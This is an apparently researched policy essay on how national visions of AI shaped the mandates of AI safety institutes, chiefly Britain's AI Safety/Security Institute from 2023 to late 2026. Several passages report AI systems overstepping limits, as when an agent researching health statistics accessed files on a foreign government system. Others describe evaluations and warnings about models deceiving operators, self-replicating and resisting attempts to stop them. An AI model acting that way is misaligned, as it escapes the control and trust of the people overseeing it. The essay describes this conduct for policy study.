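# How national visions of AI shaped the mandates of AI safety institutes

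## What AI safety institutes are, and what a sociotechnical imaginary is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence, researches its risks or writes guidance on handling them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since set one up. Most took similar names and many belong to one international network, but their governments gave them different jobs. Britain built a testing and research organisation with dozens of technical staff. The United States placed its institute inside the federal standards agency and gave it far less money. The European Union assigned the role to an office that also enforces a law, while Singapore gave it to an existing research centre. The British and American governments have since removed "safety" from their institutes'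 names.

One explanation for these differences is that each country designed its institute to fit its existing view of what AI was for and what could go wrong with it. Scholars call such a view a *sociotechnical imaginary* when a society shares it and builds institutions around it. There are also simpler explanations. An agency that writes standards will probably write standards for AI, an institute with a small budget can do little testing, and new governments tend to rename what their predecessors created. Choosing between these explanations requires being clear about what the institutes are and what the term "imaginary" implies.

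### What the institutes do

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something close to one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares them, and they differ even in broad outline.

| Jurisdiction | Body in 2024 | Main activities | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
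| United States | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million for set-up |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million for set-up, in 2022 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
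| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The sums cover different periods, and two of them are for set-up only, so they allow no more than a rough comparison.

Most of these bodies carry out model evaluation, meaning structured testing of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues group the institutes' work, which centres on evaluation, into research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly empirical and includes better testing methods, some basic work on making AI systems safe, and efforts to build up safety research as a field. Standards work ranges from voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to rules in the EU that feed into binding regulation. Cooperation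 means acting as a go-between for governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad.

The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers at the time of that comparison. They could test a model and publish what they found, but they could not fine its developer or forbid its release. An institute without such powers needs companies to give it access to their models. Some analysts have worried that the resulting closeness to industry, however productive, could compromise the institutes' impartiality.

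Araujo and colleagues trace AI safety institutes back to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus government work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan established one in February 2024.

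The governments at Bletchley also signed a joint declaration that supplied much of the vocabulary the institutes later used. The signatories located particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that have dangerous abilities. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model that qualified in 2023 may not qualify later. The signatories described two sources of harm, deliberate misuse and failures of control in which a system does not follow human intent. They expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. "Frontier risk" has become the usual shorthand for the most severe risks, namely help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over AI.

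The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration also agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which is broad enough to fit almost any government's existing policy. A country could set up an institute for either catastrophic risks or trustworthy AI in general and claim to be carrying out the declaration.

Araujo and colleagues reserved the term "first wave" for the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three are technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, and none has general responsibility for AI in its country. The argument for this narrow remit is that existing agencies can deal with AI in medicine or transport, but the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need specialists to keep up with them. The other four jurisdictions fit less well. The EU's AI Office does much of what an institute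 does, but it also regulates AI across the whole European market. Singapore redirected an existing body, Canada had so far published little, and France had included innovation alongside safety from the start. Araujo and colleagues wondered whether the French approach might begin a second wave of institutes, more attractive to developing countries, that would pursue the benefits of AI as well as its safety. They also noted a Chinese AI Safety Network but found it had few strong links to the government.

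Their account is descriptive, and they say explicitly that explaining why the institutes emerged was beyond its scope. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* partly explains the differences between them. Some governments built an institute from nothing, and Britain ran its own like a start-up, drawing on lessons from the COVID pandemic. Others extended an institution that already had a different remit. The EU's AI Office is the clearest case, since it inherited a regulatory agenda that predates the public arrival of generative AI. On this account, an institute takes much of its mandate from the institution that houses it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one government wanted a start-up and another was content to give an existing office a new task.

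### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The concept that might answer this question, the sociotechnical imaginary, comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. It was designed for comparing countries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, outlined a two-year project, starting in 2007, on nuclear power, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology in the United States, South Korea and Germany. They wanted to explain why new technologies are so often accepted in one country and resisted in another. Genetically modified crops had set off a trade dispute between the United States and the EU, and national rules on embryo research differed. They argued that there was no single global public ready to accept whatever had gained acceptance elsewhere.

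Jasanoff and colleagues illustrated the point with Hwang Woo-suk, a celebrated South Korean cloning researcher. His team reported in 2005 that it had made stem cell lines matched to individual patients, but it then emerged that he had fabricated results and broken ethical rules. In one radio station's poll, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give the team a second chance if it had the home-grown technology to produce cloned embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues thought this reflected a national hope of securing the country's economic future with Korean technology, rather than ignorance of the scandal. The example shows what the concept is meant to describe, but one poll about a national hero is thin evidence for their explanation, since loyalty to Hwang could have produced the same answer.

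In the proposal, an imaginary consists of "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on innovative scientific or technological projects. It both describes a future that people think they can reach and recommends it. Most scholars now quote Jasanoff's version, from the 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles on the subject, gives it in full: sociotechnical imaginaries are "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Shared ideas about social life and social order drive these visions, and people believe they can attain that order through science and technology.

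"Collectively held" means that a group must share the vision, so the private enthusiasm of one minister or founder does not count. The group need not be a nation. The 2009 version of the concept dealt with national projects and ideas of nationhood, and the 2015 revision extended it to companies, social movements and professional societies. This matters for the institutes because a circle of officials and AI researchers may hold a vision that their country as a whole does not share.

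"Institutionally stabilised" means that the vision has become part of lasting things such as budgets, agencies, laws and infrastructure. Jasanoff and Kim tied the original concept closely to the state because a state can act on a vision by selecting priorities and allocating money. In an AI safety institute's first year, nobody could tell whether it was helping to stabilise an imaginary or was a short-lived response to the news.

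"Publicly performed" requires that people act out the vision where others can see it, in speeches, exhibitions, ceremonies or summits, so a strategy kept inside a ministry does not qualify.

In Jasanoff's definition, the imagined order is both attainable through advances in science and technology and "supportive of" them, so the influence runs both ways. The vision steers the technology, and the technology then changes what people can imagine. STS scholars call this mutual shaping *co-production*. It is a reasonable view of how societies work, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate.

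An imaginary also differs from policy agendas and problem frames, which are more explicit, more goal-directed and more tied to a single issue, according to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*. Master narratives are similar to imaginaries too, but they draw more on historical memory and are less focused on the future. A national AI strategy is a policy agenda, so its list of targets is not an imaginary, although the document may contain traces of one.

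### Nuclear power in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim introduced the concept to a wider readership in *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The technology was largely the same in both countries, and both connected it with national standing, but they gave it very different meanings. The US federal government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape its makers' control, and its central promise was to contain it. In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development". The Korean state incorporated an idea from abroad into its own scientific and political practice.

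South Korea's case illustrates the parts of the definition. Two presidents publicly performed the vision, Syngman Rhee by speaking at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956 and Park Chung Hee by addressing the country's first national congress of scientists and technologists ten years later. In 1972 Park firmly stabilised the vision by issuing an authoritarian constitution with a new article, in the chapter on the economy, that called for promoting science and technology for economic development. There are signs that people outside government shared the vision. Many activists who opposed or doubted nuclear power welcomed a later project to supply South Korean reactors to North Korea, although they also expected it to ease tension and hardship on the peninsula.

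The two visions went with different kinds of regulation. The United States and South Korea both capped the compensation payable after a nuclear accident, but South Korea's cap was much lower. It was 3 billion won in 1975, then worth about $6.2 million. The government raised it to 6 billion won in 1987 and 50 billion in 2001, still far below the American total of $10 billion. A low cap makes power stations cheaper to run and leaves more of the risk with the people who live near them, roughly what one would expect of a state that saw nuclear power mainly as a source of growth.

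The United States and South Korea differed in a similar way over nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy, which began burying military waste in New Mexico in 1999, sought to extend containment into the distant future by planning "permanent markers" to keep people from digging there by accident. South Korea's government offered regional development to attract a host for its own waste, including a $300 million subsidy, $8.5 million a year in fees and the headquarters of the national nuclear operator.

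Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two visions underlay the countries' different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of anti-nuclear protest. But the countries also differed in wealth, in political system and in whether they had nuclear weapons. A poor country under authoritarian rule might have chosen a low liability cap whatever its national vision. The comparison shows clearly that visions and rules fitted together, but with only two cases and so many differences, it cannot show what the rules would have been without the visions. The same problem arises with the institutes, where there are more countries but they differ in just as many ways.

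The nuclear case also shows how governments make their assurances believable. Americans tested official claims in court, and four of the disputes that Jasanoff and Kim cite reached the Supreme Court between 1978 and 1983. In South Korea, when the safety of two planned reactors became a public issue in 1988, the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out an independent review.

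Jasanoff calls this kind of difference *civic epistemology*, a term she introduced in her book *Designs on Nature* (2005). In *Civic Epistemologies*, she defines it as the culturally specific ways in which publics expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge when it makes decisions. One public may trust the judgement of respected experts, while another may want an open contest between opposing sides, or a measurement that anyone can repeat. Jasanoff has suggested using the idea well beyond regulation. In a seminar reported in the STEPS Centre's *SCIENCE, KNOWLEDGE, POWER & POLITICS*, she proposed comparing the inquiries that followed the September 11 attacks in the United States, mad cow disease (BSE) in Britain and the Bhopal gas disaster in India.

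An imaginary concerns the future a society wants, and a civic epistemology concerns what it takes to convince that society of a claim. The imaginary should therefore mainly shape an AI safety institute's purpose and which risks it covers. Civic epistemology should shape its methods: whether it has in-house experts test models behind closed doors, publishes standards for others to apply, or develops tests that companies can run and show to their customers. This distinction is an inference from the two definitions, and the scholars who coined the terms have not applied it to the institutes.

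### Imaginaries of AI

Scholars have already applied the concept to AI policy. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They chose documents that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had labelled as strategy and that contained at least some policy measures, with an exception for one American text from 2021. The fourteen texts vary in type. The Chinese texts include the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 and a white paper on standardisation. The American texts include a 2019 executive order on maintaining leadership in AI, two defence strategy summaries and the proceedings of a White House summit with industry. The French texts include the Villani report of March 2018, a speech by President Macron and the "AI for Humanity" website. The German texts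 include the country's AI strategy of November 2018, its broader high-tech strategy and its comments on an EU white paper.

Bareis and Katzenbach read all of these closely, grouped the recurring themes and asked how the themes connected. They found nearly the same story in every country: AI is coming and will change everything, the nation has to take part because its competitors will, and the outcome is uncertain, so the country needs leadership. But the countries had remarkably different pictures of the society that AI would serve, which Bareis and Katzenbach attribute to cultural, political and economic differences. Their labels for these pictures range from "AI for Humanity", the French slogan, to "a cybernetic control system". They also argue that such visions tend to become locked in, because a government that has spent heavily on one path has reasons to stay on it.

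This is useful for studying the institutes in two ways. First, all four governments called AI transformative and urged their country to lead, so finding those claims in a founding speech reveals almost nothing about that country. Only the parts that differ between countries can explain why their institutes differ. Second, all fourteen texts are older than the first institute, so they provide a dated record of what the governments said before it existed.

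The study has limits for the same purpose. It leaves out Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada. It examines the structure of arguments and pays less attention to funding and rules, so it shows what governments wrote but not whether the writing changed what they did. Bareis and Katzenbach also point out that strategies can change radically with a new government, as the American position did after the 2016 election. If a national vision changes every time the other party wins, it is hard to distinguish from a party programme.

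*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three rival groups instead of nations. Each group has its own account of AI risk, and the study represents each with one manifesto-like text. For those who fear human extinction, it uses *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation in that camp. For the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, it uses *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. For the critical scholars, who focus on harms that AI already causes, it uses the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Oldenburg and Papyshev examine what future each text describes, which groups win and lose in it, what part science plays, and how much room is left for human choice.

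The answers hardly overlap. MIRI foresees machines that disempower or kill everyone, and calls for an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits. Andreessen expects growth and abundance, and sees regulation as the main obstacle. DAIR wants communities that AI has harmed to have a say in what gets built, including the right to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each account narrows the range of policies that seem possible, because each treats the future as largely settled. They studied only one text per group and call the result a snapshot.

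The three groups still help explain the debate over the institutes. The Bletchley Declaration included loss of control, the centre of MIRI's case. The critics whom Araujo and colleagues cite faulted the first-wave institutes for neglecting either competitiveness and innovation or fairness and bias, which are fairly close to the priorities of the other two groups. So the argument over what an institute should cover looks, at least in part, like an argument between these visions within each country. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention an earlier study by Bakiner that points the same way. It examined 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found conflicting imaginaries among the companies, campaigners and others who wrote them. The singular "national imaginary" may therefore be a simplification, even where a government speaks as if there were only one.

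### When an imaginary explains a mandate

Most governments have said so much about AI that a reader can find a quotation to match almost any institute's mandate after the fact. An imaginary therefore helps to explain a mandate only if it appears in documents that predate the institute. It must also predict features of the mandate that the host agency, funding, law and party in power would not.

The check on dates addresses co-production. Ministers who found an institute will describe the future in terms that justify it, so the founding speech is part of what needs explaining and cannot also count as the cause. Of the texts above, the fourteen national strategies pass this check, but the MIRI text fails because it dates from 2025. Its ideas are much older, though, so an earlier document might work instead.

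The check on predictions is harder to pass. Suppose a government has spent years describing AI as the solution to its shortage of workers, and then opens an institute in its standards agency that writes technical standards. The vision came first, but a standards agency would have written standards anyway, so the vision doesn't explain the institute's work. If ministers also told the institute to study how care robots treat elderly patients, which was neither part of the agency's usual work nor required by any statute, that would be some evidence that the vision shaped the mandate. But if a government renames its institute soon after an election, while the country's longer-standing vision of AI stays the same, the party in power is a better explanation than the vision.

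Some STS scholars would object that the concept was never meant to be used this way. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* describe a style of comparison that aims to bring out assumptions people in one country take for granted, which become visible only next to another country's. It does not necessarily look for "causal connections that can be generalized across cases". That is a legitimate aim, and one could study the institutes this way without any test. But saying that a vision shaped a mandate is a causal claim, and anyone who makes it has to rule out other causes. The Harvard STS Program also cautions that official texts favour the imaginations of elites. Founding documents are official texts, so they are good evidence of what a government wanted but weak evidence of what its citizens wanted. "Collectively held" is therefore likely to be the part of the definition with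 the least support.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on the institutes. Web searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries to them as a group, though one may exist. This gap would not be surprising, because Hendriks and colleagues found that energy was the most common subject in the literature and that AI appeared only in a wider cluster on data, digitalisation and social media. Their sample ends in 2021, two years before the first institute. Existing work covers national visions of AI and describes the institutes, but the link between the two has to be traced through each country's own documents, read in date order.

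## United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

Boris Johnson's government set out an official view of AI in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, two years before Britain had an AI safety institute. The strategy was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". The government would invest in research, computing power and skills, spread AI through the economy, and build what it hoped would be the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system for governing AI. Most of the strategy concerned growth, but in one sentence the government also promised to take seriously the long-term risk of an artificial general intelligence whose aims did not match human ones.

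Rishi Sunak's government set out its approach to AI governance in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI regulator and, initially, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. Ministers argued that strict rules introduced too early would hold back innovation.

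Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison suggests that much of this could have come from any country, so the word "superpower" explains little. The UK's aim to lead the world in governing AI while passing few rules is more distinctive, and it means the country needs something other than legislation to offer.

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. He said in the speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also did not want AI companies to assess themselves. If understanding has to come before law, a team of government experts with no legal powers is a reasonable first step. This approach fits the white paper closely, although the white paper had not proposed such a team.

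### Minimising surprise

The UK government turned the speech into a mandate in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper presented to Parliament that November. The paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unforeseen advances in AI. This is an unusual aim for a public body, because it put informing governments about what was coming ahead of making AI safer. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She wanted the institute to move the discussion of AI risk from the speculative towards the empirical.

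The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations would cover four areas.

- **Dual-use capabilities** were abilities that could help someone cause harm, for example in cybercrime, chemical or biological science, or large disinformation campaigns.
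- **Societal impacts** included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation, psychological effects, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security** concerned how well a model's safeguards held when someone tried to break them.
- **Loss of control** covered abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help and adapting to attempts to stop it. Testers might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

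The UK government stated explicitly that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide government regulation. It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily. The leading developers had already promised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their models, but ministers said only that they would "seek" the same for the institute.

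Ministers gave two reasons for having the state do this work. Tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, and most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results.

The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. They also gave it priority access to public supercomputers, including the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol. The technology department kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, so the institute focused more narrowly on safety than the taskforce had.

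The AI Safety Institute grew quickly. In its third progress report, it counted 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had begun testing advanced systems before their release and had hired Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts, which was part of its mandate.

The host agency explains rather little of this design. Britain already had a national measurement laboratory and a national institute for data science and AI, the Alan Turing Institute, and ministers could have given either the job. They preferred a new team inside government that worked like a start-up. The earlier vision of Britain as a science power and the wish of a few well-placed people, including Hogarth, to build such a team could each explain that choice.

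The institute's lack of powers has two good explanations. One is the white paper's preference for light regulation. The other is that a minister can assemble a research team in weeks, while a regulator with powers over companies normally needs an Act of Parliament. The evidence from 2023 does not show which is correct.

The older vision is weakest at explaining the institute's choice of risks. One could not have predicted from a single sentence about artificial general intelligence in a long strategy that the institute would make loss of control one of its four priorities. ChatGPT and the public warnings from AI researchers that followed it explain this choice better. They came after the strategy and before the institute, and Donelan herself pointed to ChatGPT. The vision therefore seems to have influenced the institute's form more than its subject.

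The institute's methods relate to the other concept, civic epistemology, which is how a society decides which claims to believe. In *Designs on Nature*, Jasanoff described a British habit of trusting experienced people with a record of public service. The institute fits that habit because experts inside the state examine a model and the public relies on their judgement. However, testers in any country have good reason to work in private when they check whether a model can help make a weapon.

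Opinion polling from the time is also inconclusive. Shortly before the launch, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reported the results of a survey of nine countries. In Britain, 62 percent of respondents backed a government institute to evaluate powerful AI, and 76 percent wanted independent experts to test such systems. That is some evidence that people outside government shared part of the vision. But majorities in the other countries also wanted expert testing, including 76 percent in Singapore and 59 percent in Japan, where support was lowest.

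### A new name in Munich

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The accompanying government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lets readers compare the two mandates risk by risk.

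| Risk | Founding paper, November 2023 | Renaming release, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Named, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Expressly excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Expressly excluded |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Named | Not named |
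| Loss of control | Named as one of four priorities | Not named |

The main addition was a new team on crime, which would work with the Home Office. One of its first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Excluding bias narrowed the institute's remit, since ministers had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for it in 2023. They had never given it any work on freedom of speech, so that exclusion was probably meant for a particular audience. In Munich on the day of the release, the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked European governments, including Britain's, over free speech. Nothing in the release connects the exclusion to his remarks, and officials must have drafted it earlier, but American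 hostility to anything that resembled policing speech was already well known.

The government had also changed what it meant by "security". In the 2023 founding paper, it defined AI *security* as protecting AI systems from attackers, such as people trying to steal a model. AI *safety* was broader and covered preventing all harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to individuals or to nations. Under those definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon is a safety problem. In 2025 ministers called that a "security" problem, so the institute's new name did not mean that it would focus on protecting AI systems from attackers.

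Ministers described the change both as a new focus and as a continuation of existing work, two accounts that are not easy to reconcile. In the release, Kyle presented it as the next step in a revitalised institute, with a "renewed focus" on protecting citizens, but promised in the same sentence that the work "won't change". Hogarth said that the institute had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He gave similar reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, again listing weapons, cyberattacks and crime while accepting that risks might also come from the models themselves (Kyle, 2025).

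The other reason for the change was economic. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world, but said none of it would be possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, on using AI in public services. The argument is that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and will trust it more if they see the state guarding against its worst uses. Sunak's ministers had made the same argument in 2023, when they said safer AI would "pave the way" for wider adoption.

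Critics objected to what the institute had dropped and to its new partnership with the defence laboratory. AI Now (2025), an American research institute that studies the social effects of AI, took the partnership as a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It warned that cyber vulnerabilities make these systems seriously risky in such settings. If that is right, an institute that helps the armed forces use the models it tests might find it harder to declare them unfit for that use. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who had already complained that the first institutes neglected fairness and bias, and the renaming gave those critics further grounds.

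The institute's research programme changed less than its name. The AI Security Institute now lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how people can oversee systems that might not behave as intended) among its main research areas. Alignment and control are the 2023 loss-of-control agenda in more technical terms. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked how the government was preparing for AI that escapes human control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department and now the minister for AI, replied that the institute was researching the problem (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

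Some of the work on society also continued. In December 2025 the institute's researchers reported that language models trained to be politically persuasive became markedly more persuasive and less accurate. The same month they found that nearly one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still had a research area called "human influence", and in June it published a five-language benchmark based on how people question an AI about what it is.

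Judging by what the institute chose to publish, its work changed a lot on bias and little on nearly everything else. A breakdown of staff and spending by subject might show a bigger shift. But Kyle's claim that the work would not change is closer to the truth than his press release made it look, except on bias, which he had explicitly ruled out.

The long-standing British vision of AI cannot by itself explain the institute's new name, because it hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Labour and the Conservatives both wanted growth through AI, and both thought that the public needed reassurance first. Labour had come to power seven months before the renaming, and a new administration had taken office in Washington in January 2025. Either change of government would explain the timing better. The vision may help explain why the government kept the institute, since a government that only wanted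 to distance itself from its predecessor could have closed it or merged it with another body.

### Codebreakers and factory inspectors

Andy Burnham moved the AI Security Institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, after becoming prime minister and abolishing the technology department. The institute's official page places it in the Cabinet Office. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has dropped its earlier promise to minimise surprise, though the idea is much the same.

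The move is a small test of the theory that an institute takes its mandate from its host, and the results so far are mixed. The institute still tests models and researches safeguards, as it did in the technology department, but it has also taken on work that suits a body close to the prime minister. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the institute was helping to plan how the government would respond when AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own, cause serious harm. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether such tasks will crowd out the research.

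Narayan gave the fullest recent statement of the British vision in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. An imaginary has to be publicly performed, and the speech did this for the British vision. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) began with the Industrial Revolution. Narayan said that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories but the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that government has to protect the people who are harmed when technology shifts the balance of power, and that it needs expert institutions as well as laws to do so.

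Later he linked the codebreakers of Bletchley Park to the scientists at the institute. Donelan had drawn on the same theme in her 2023 foreword, quoting Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good, who thought it was sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". Ministers from rival parties, three years apart, placed the institute in the same national story, in which brilliant people working for the state master a dangerous technology in time. This is perhaps the best evidence that Britain has a national imaginary of AI that goes beyond party programmes.

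The two historical examples suggest different kinds of institute, however. The codebreakers produced secret knowledge for a government that then decided what to do with it, which is close to what the institute does. The factory inspectors could enter a mill while it was working, question the people inside and enforce the law, and at first they had the powers of magistrates. The institute has none of these powers. Narayan used the inspectors to praise institutions with expertise, but their history better supports giving such institutions legal powers.

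Speakers can also pick whichever real episode of national history suits the policy. In February 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, told company founders about the Great Exhibition of 1851, when the world came to London to see the first mass-produced consumer goods. Eight months later, the same minister cited child labour in the mills of the Industrial Revolution as a warning. These references show that ministers expect the British public to recognise this history, but not that the history determined the policy.

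Recent events are a simpler explanation for the darker tone. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026), which covers the speech, reports that an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had accessed files on an Australian government system in June 2026. Narayan called a breach of Britain's own cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable". He also promised that humans would stay in charge of machines, a theme ministers had largely avoided in the 2025 release.

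Within two weeks, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute to fund testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the taskforce's initial £100 million. He described his plans as "a distinctively British approach to AI" that would protect workers and defend the national interest.

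Most of the money for security did not go to the institute. Healey put £165 million into biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. Another £60 million went into using AI agents for cyber defence, and £70 million into a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The institute is now one of several bodies in a larger programme. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits do not go to the institute, but they mean that the British state benefits from two companies whose products it is supposed to examine independently.

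The institute's next major public act was a warning to the prime minister, which its directors wrote on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They observed that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Current safety techniques, they said, had significant limitations, and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The directors thought that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

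The letter is closer to the institute's 2023 mandate than to its 2025 one. In 2023 ministers asked the institute to watch for AI that helps build more powerful AI, and to act as an early warning system. When they renamed it in 2025, they did not mention loss of control, yet the renamed institute's first major public warning was about that risk. The staff appear to have kept working to the founding paper despite the new name.

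*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before a committee of senior MPs. He read its conclusion aloud there and called for a principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which he intends to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20. In less than two years, ministers had gone from rejecting doomsayers to warning of "a dangerous tipping point". The change of prime minister explains some of this shift. The letter also explains some of it, and suggests that the institute can now influence the national vision as well as express it, which STS scholars would call co-production.

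### Whether testing is enough without legal powers

The institute still cannot compel developers to do anything. In a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, made before the institute was renamed, the Labour government had promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems, and a stronger role for the institute. By December 2025, Narayan (2025) was describing that role, in *Artificial Intelligence*, as building an evidence base on the risks. On 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, he told an audience at Imperial that the government would legislate wherever necessary.

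Governments of two different parties have therefore reached roughly the same position. This helps a little to explain whether the institute lacks powers because Britain prefers light regulation or because laws take time, which was unclear in 2023. Labour has had more than two years and a large majority, so lack of time alone no longer explains it. A lasting preference for light regulation could, but so could fear of losing investment or annoying Washington.

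Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that the institute, even without powers, employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before their release, which few other governments can do. In principle, regulators can use its findings in their own fields. A minister gave that answer when a peer asked in the House of Lords whether existing regulatory structures were adequate, in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Ministers can also argue that a law would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American and, as Narayan noted in his Imperial speech, anyone can obtain the increasingly capable models that developers distribute openly.

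The institute's weak point is its access to AI models. In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and the institute was soon testing a new Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. But the need to negotiate showed that its access was not secure. Narayan insisted in the same statement that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks, but it still needed their consent to do its own checks.

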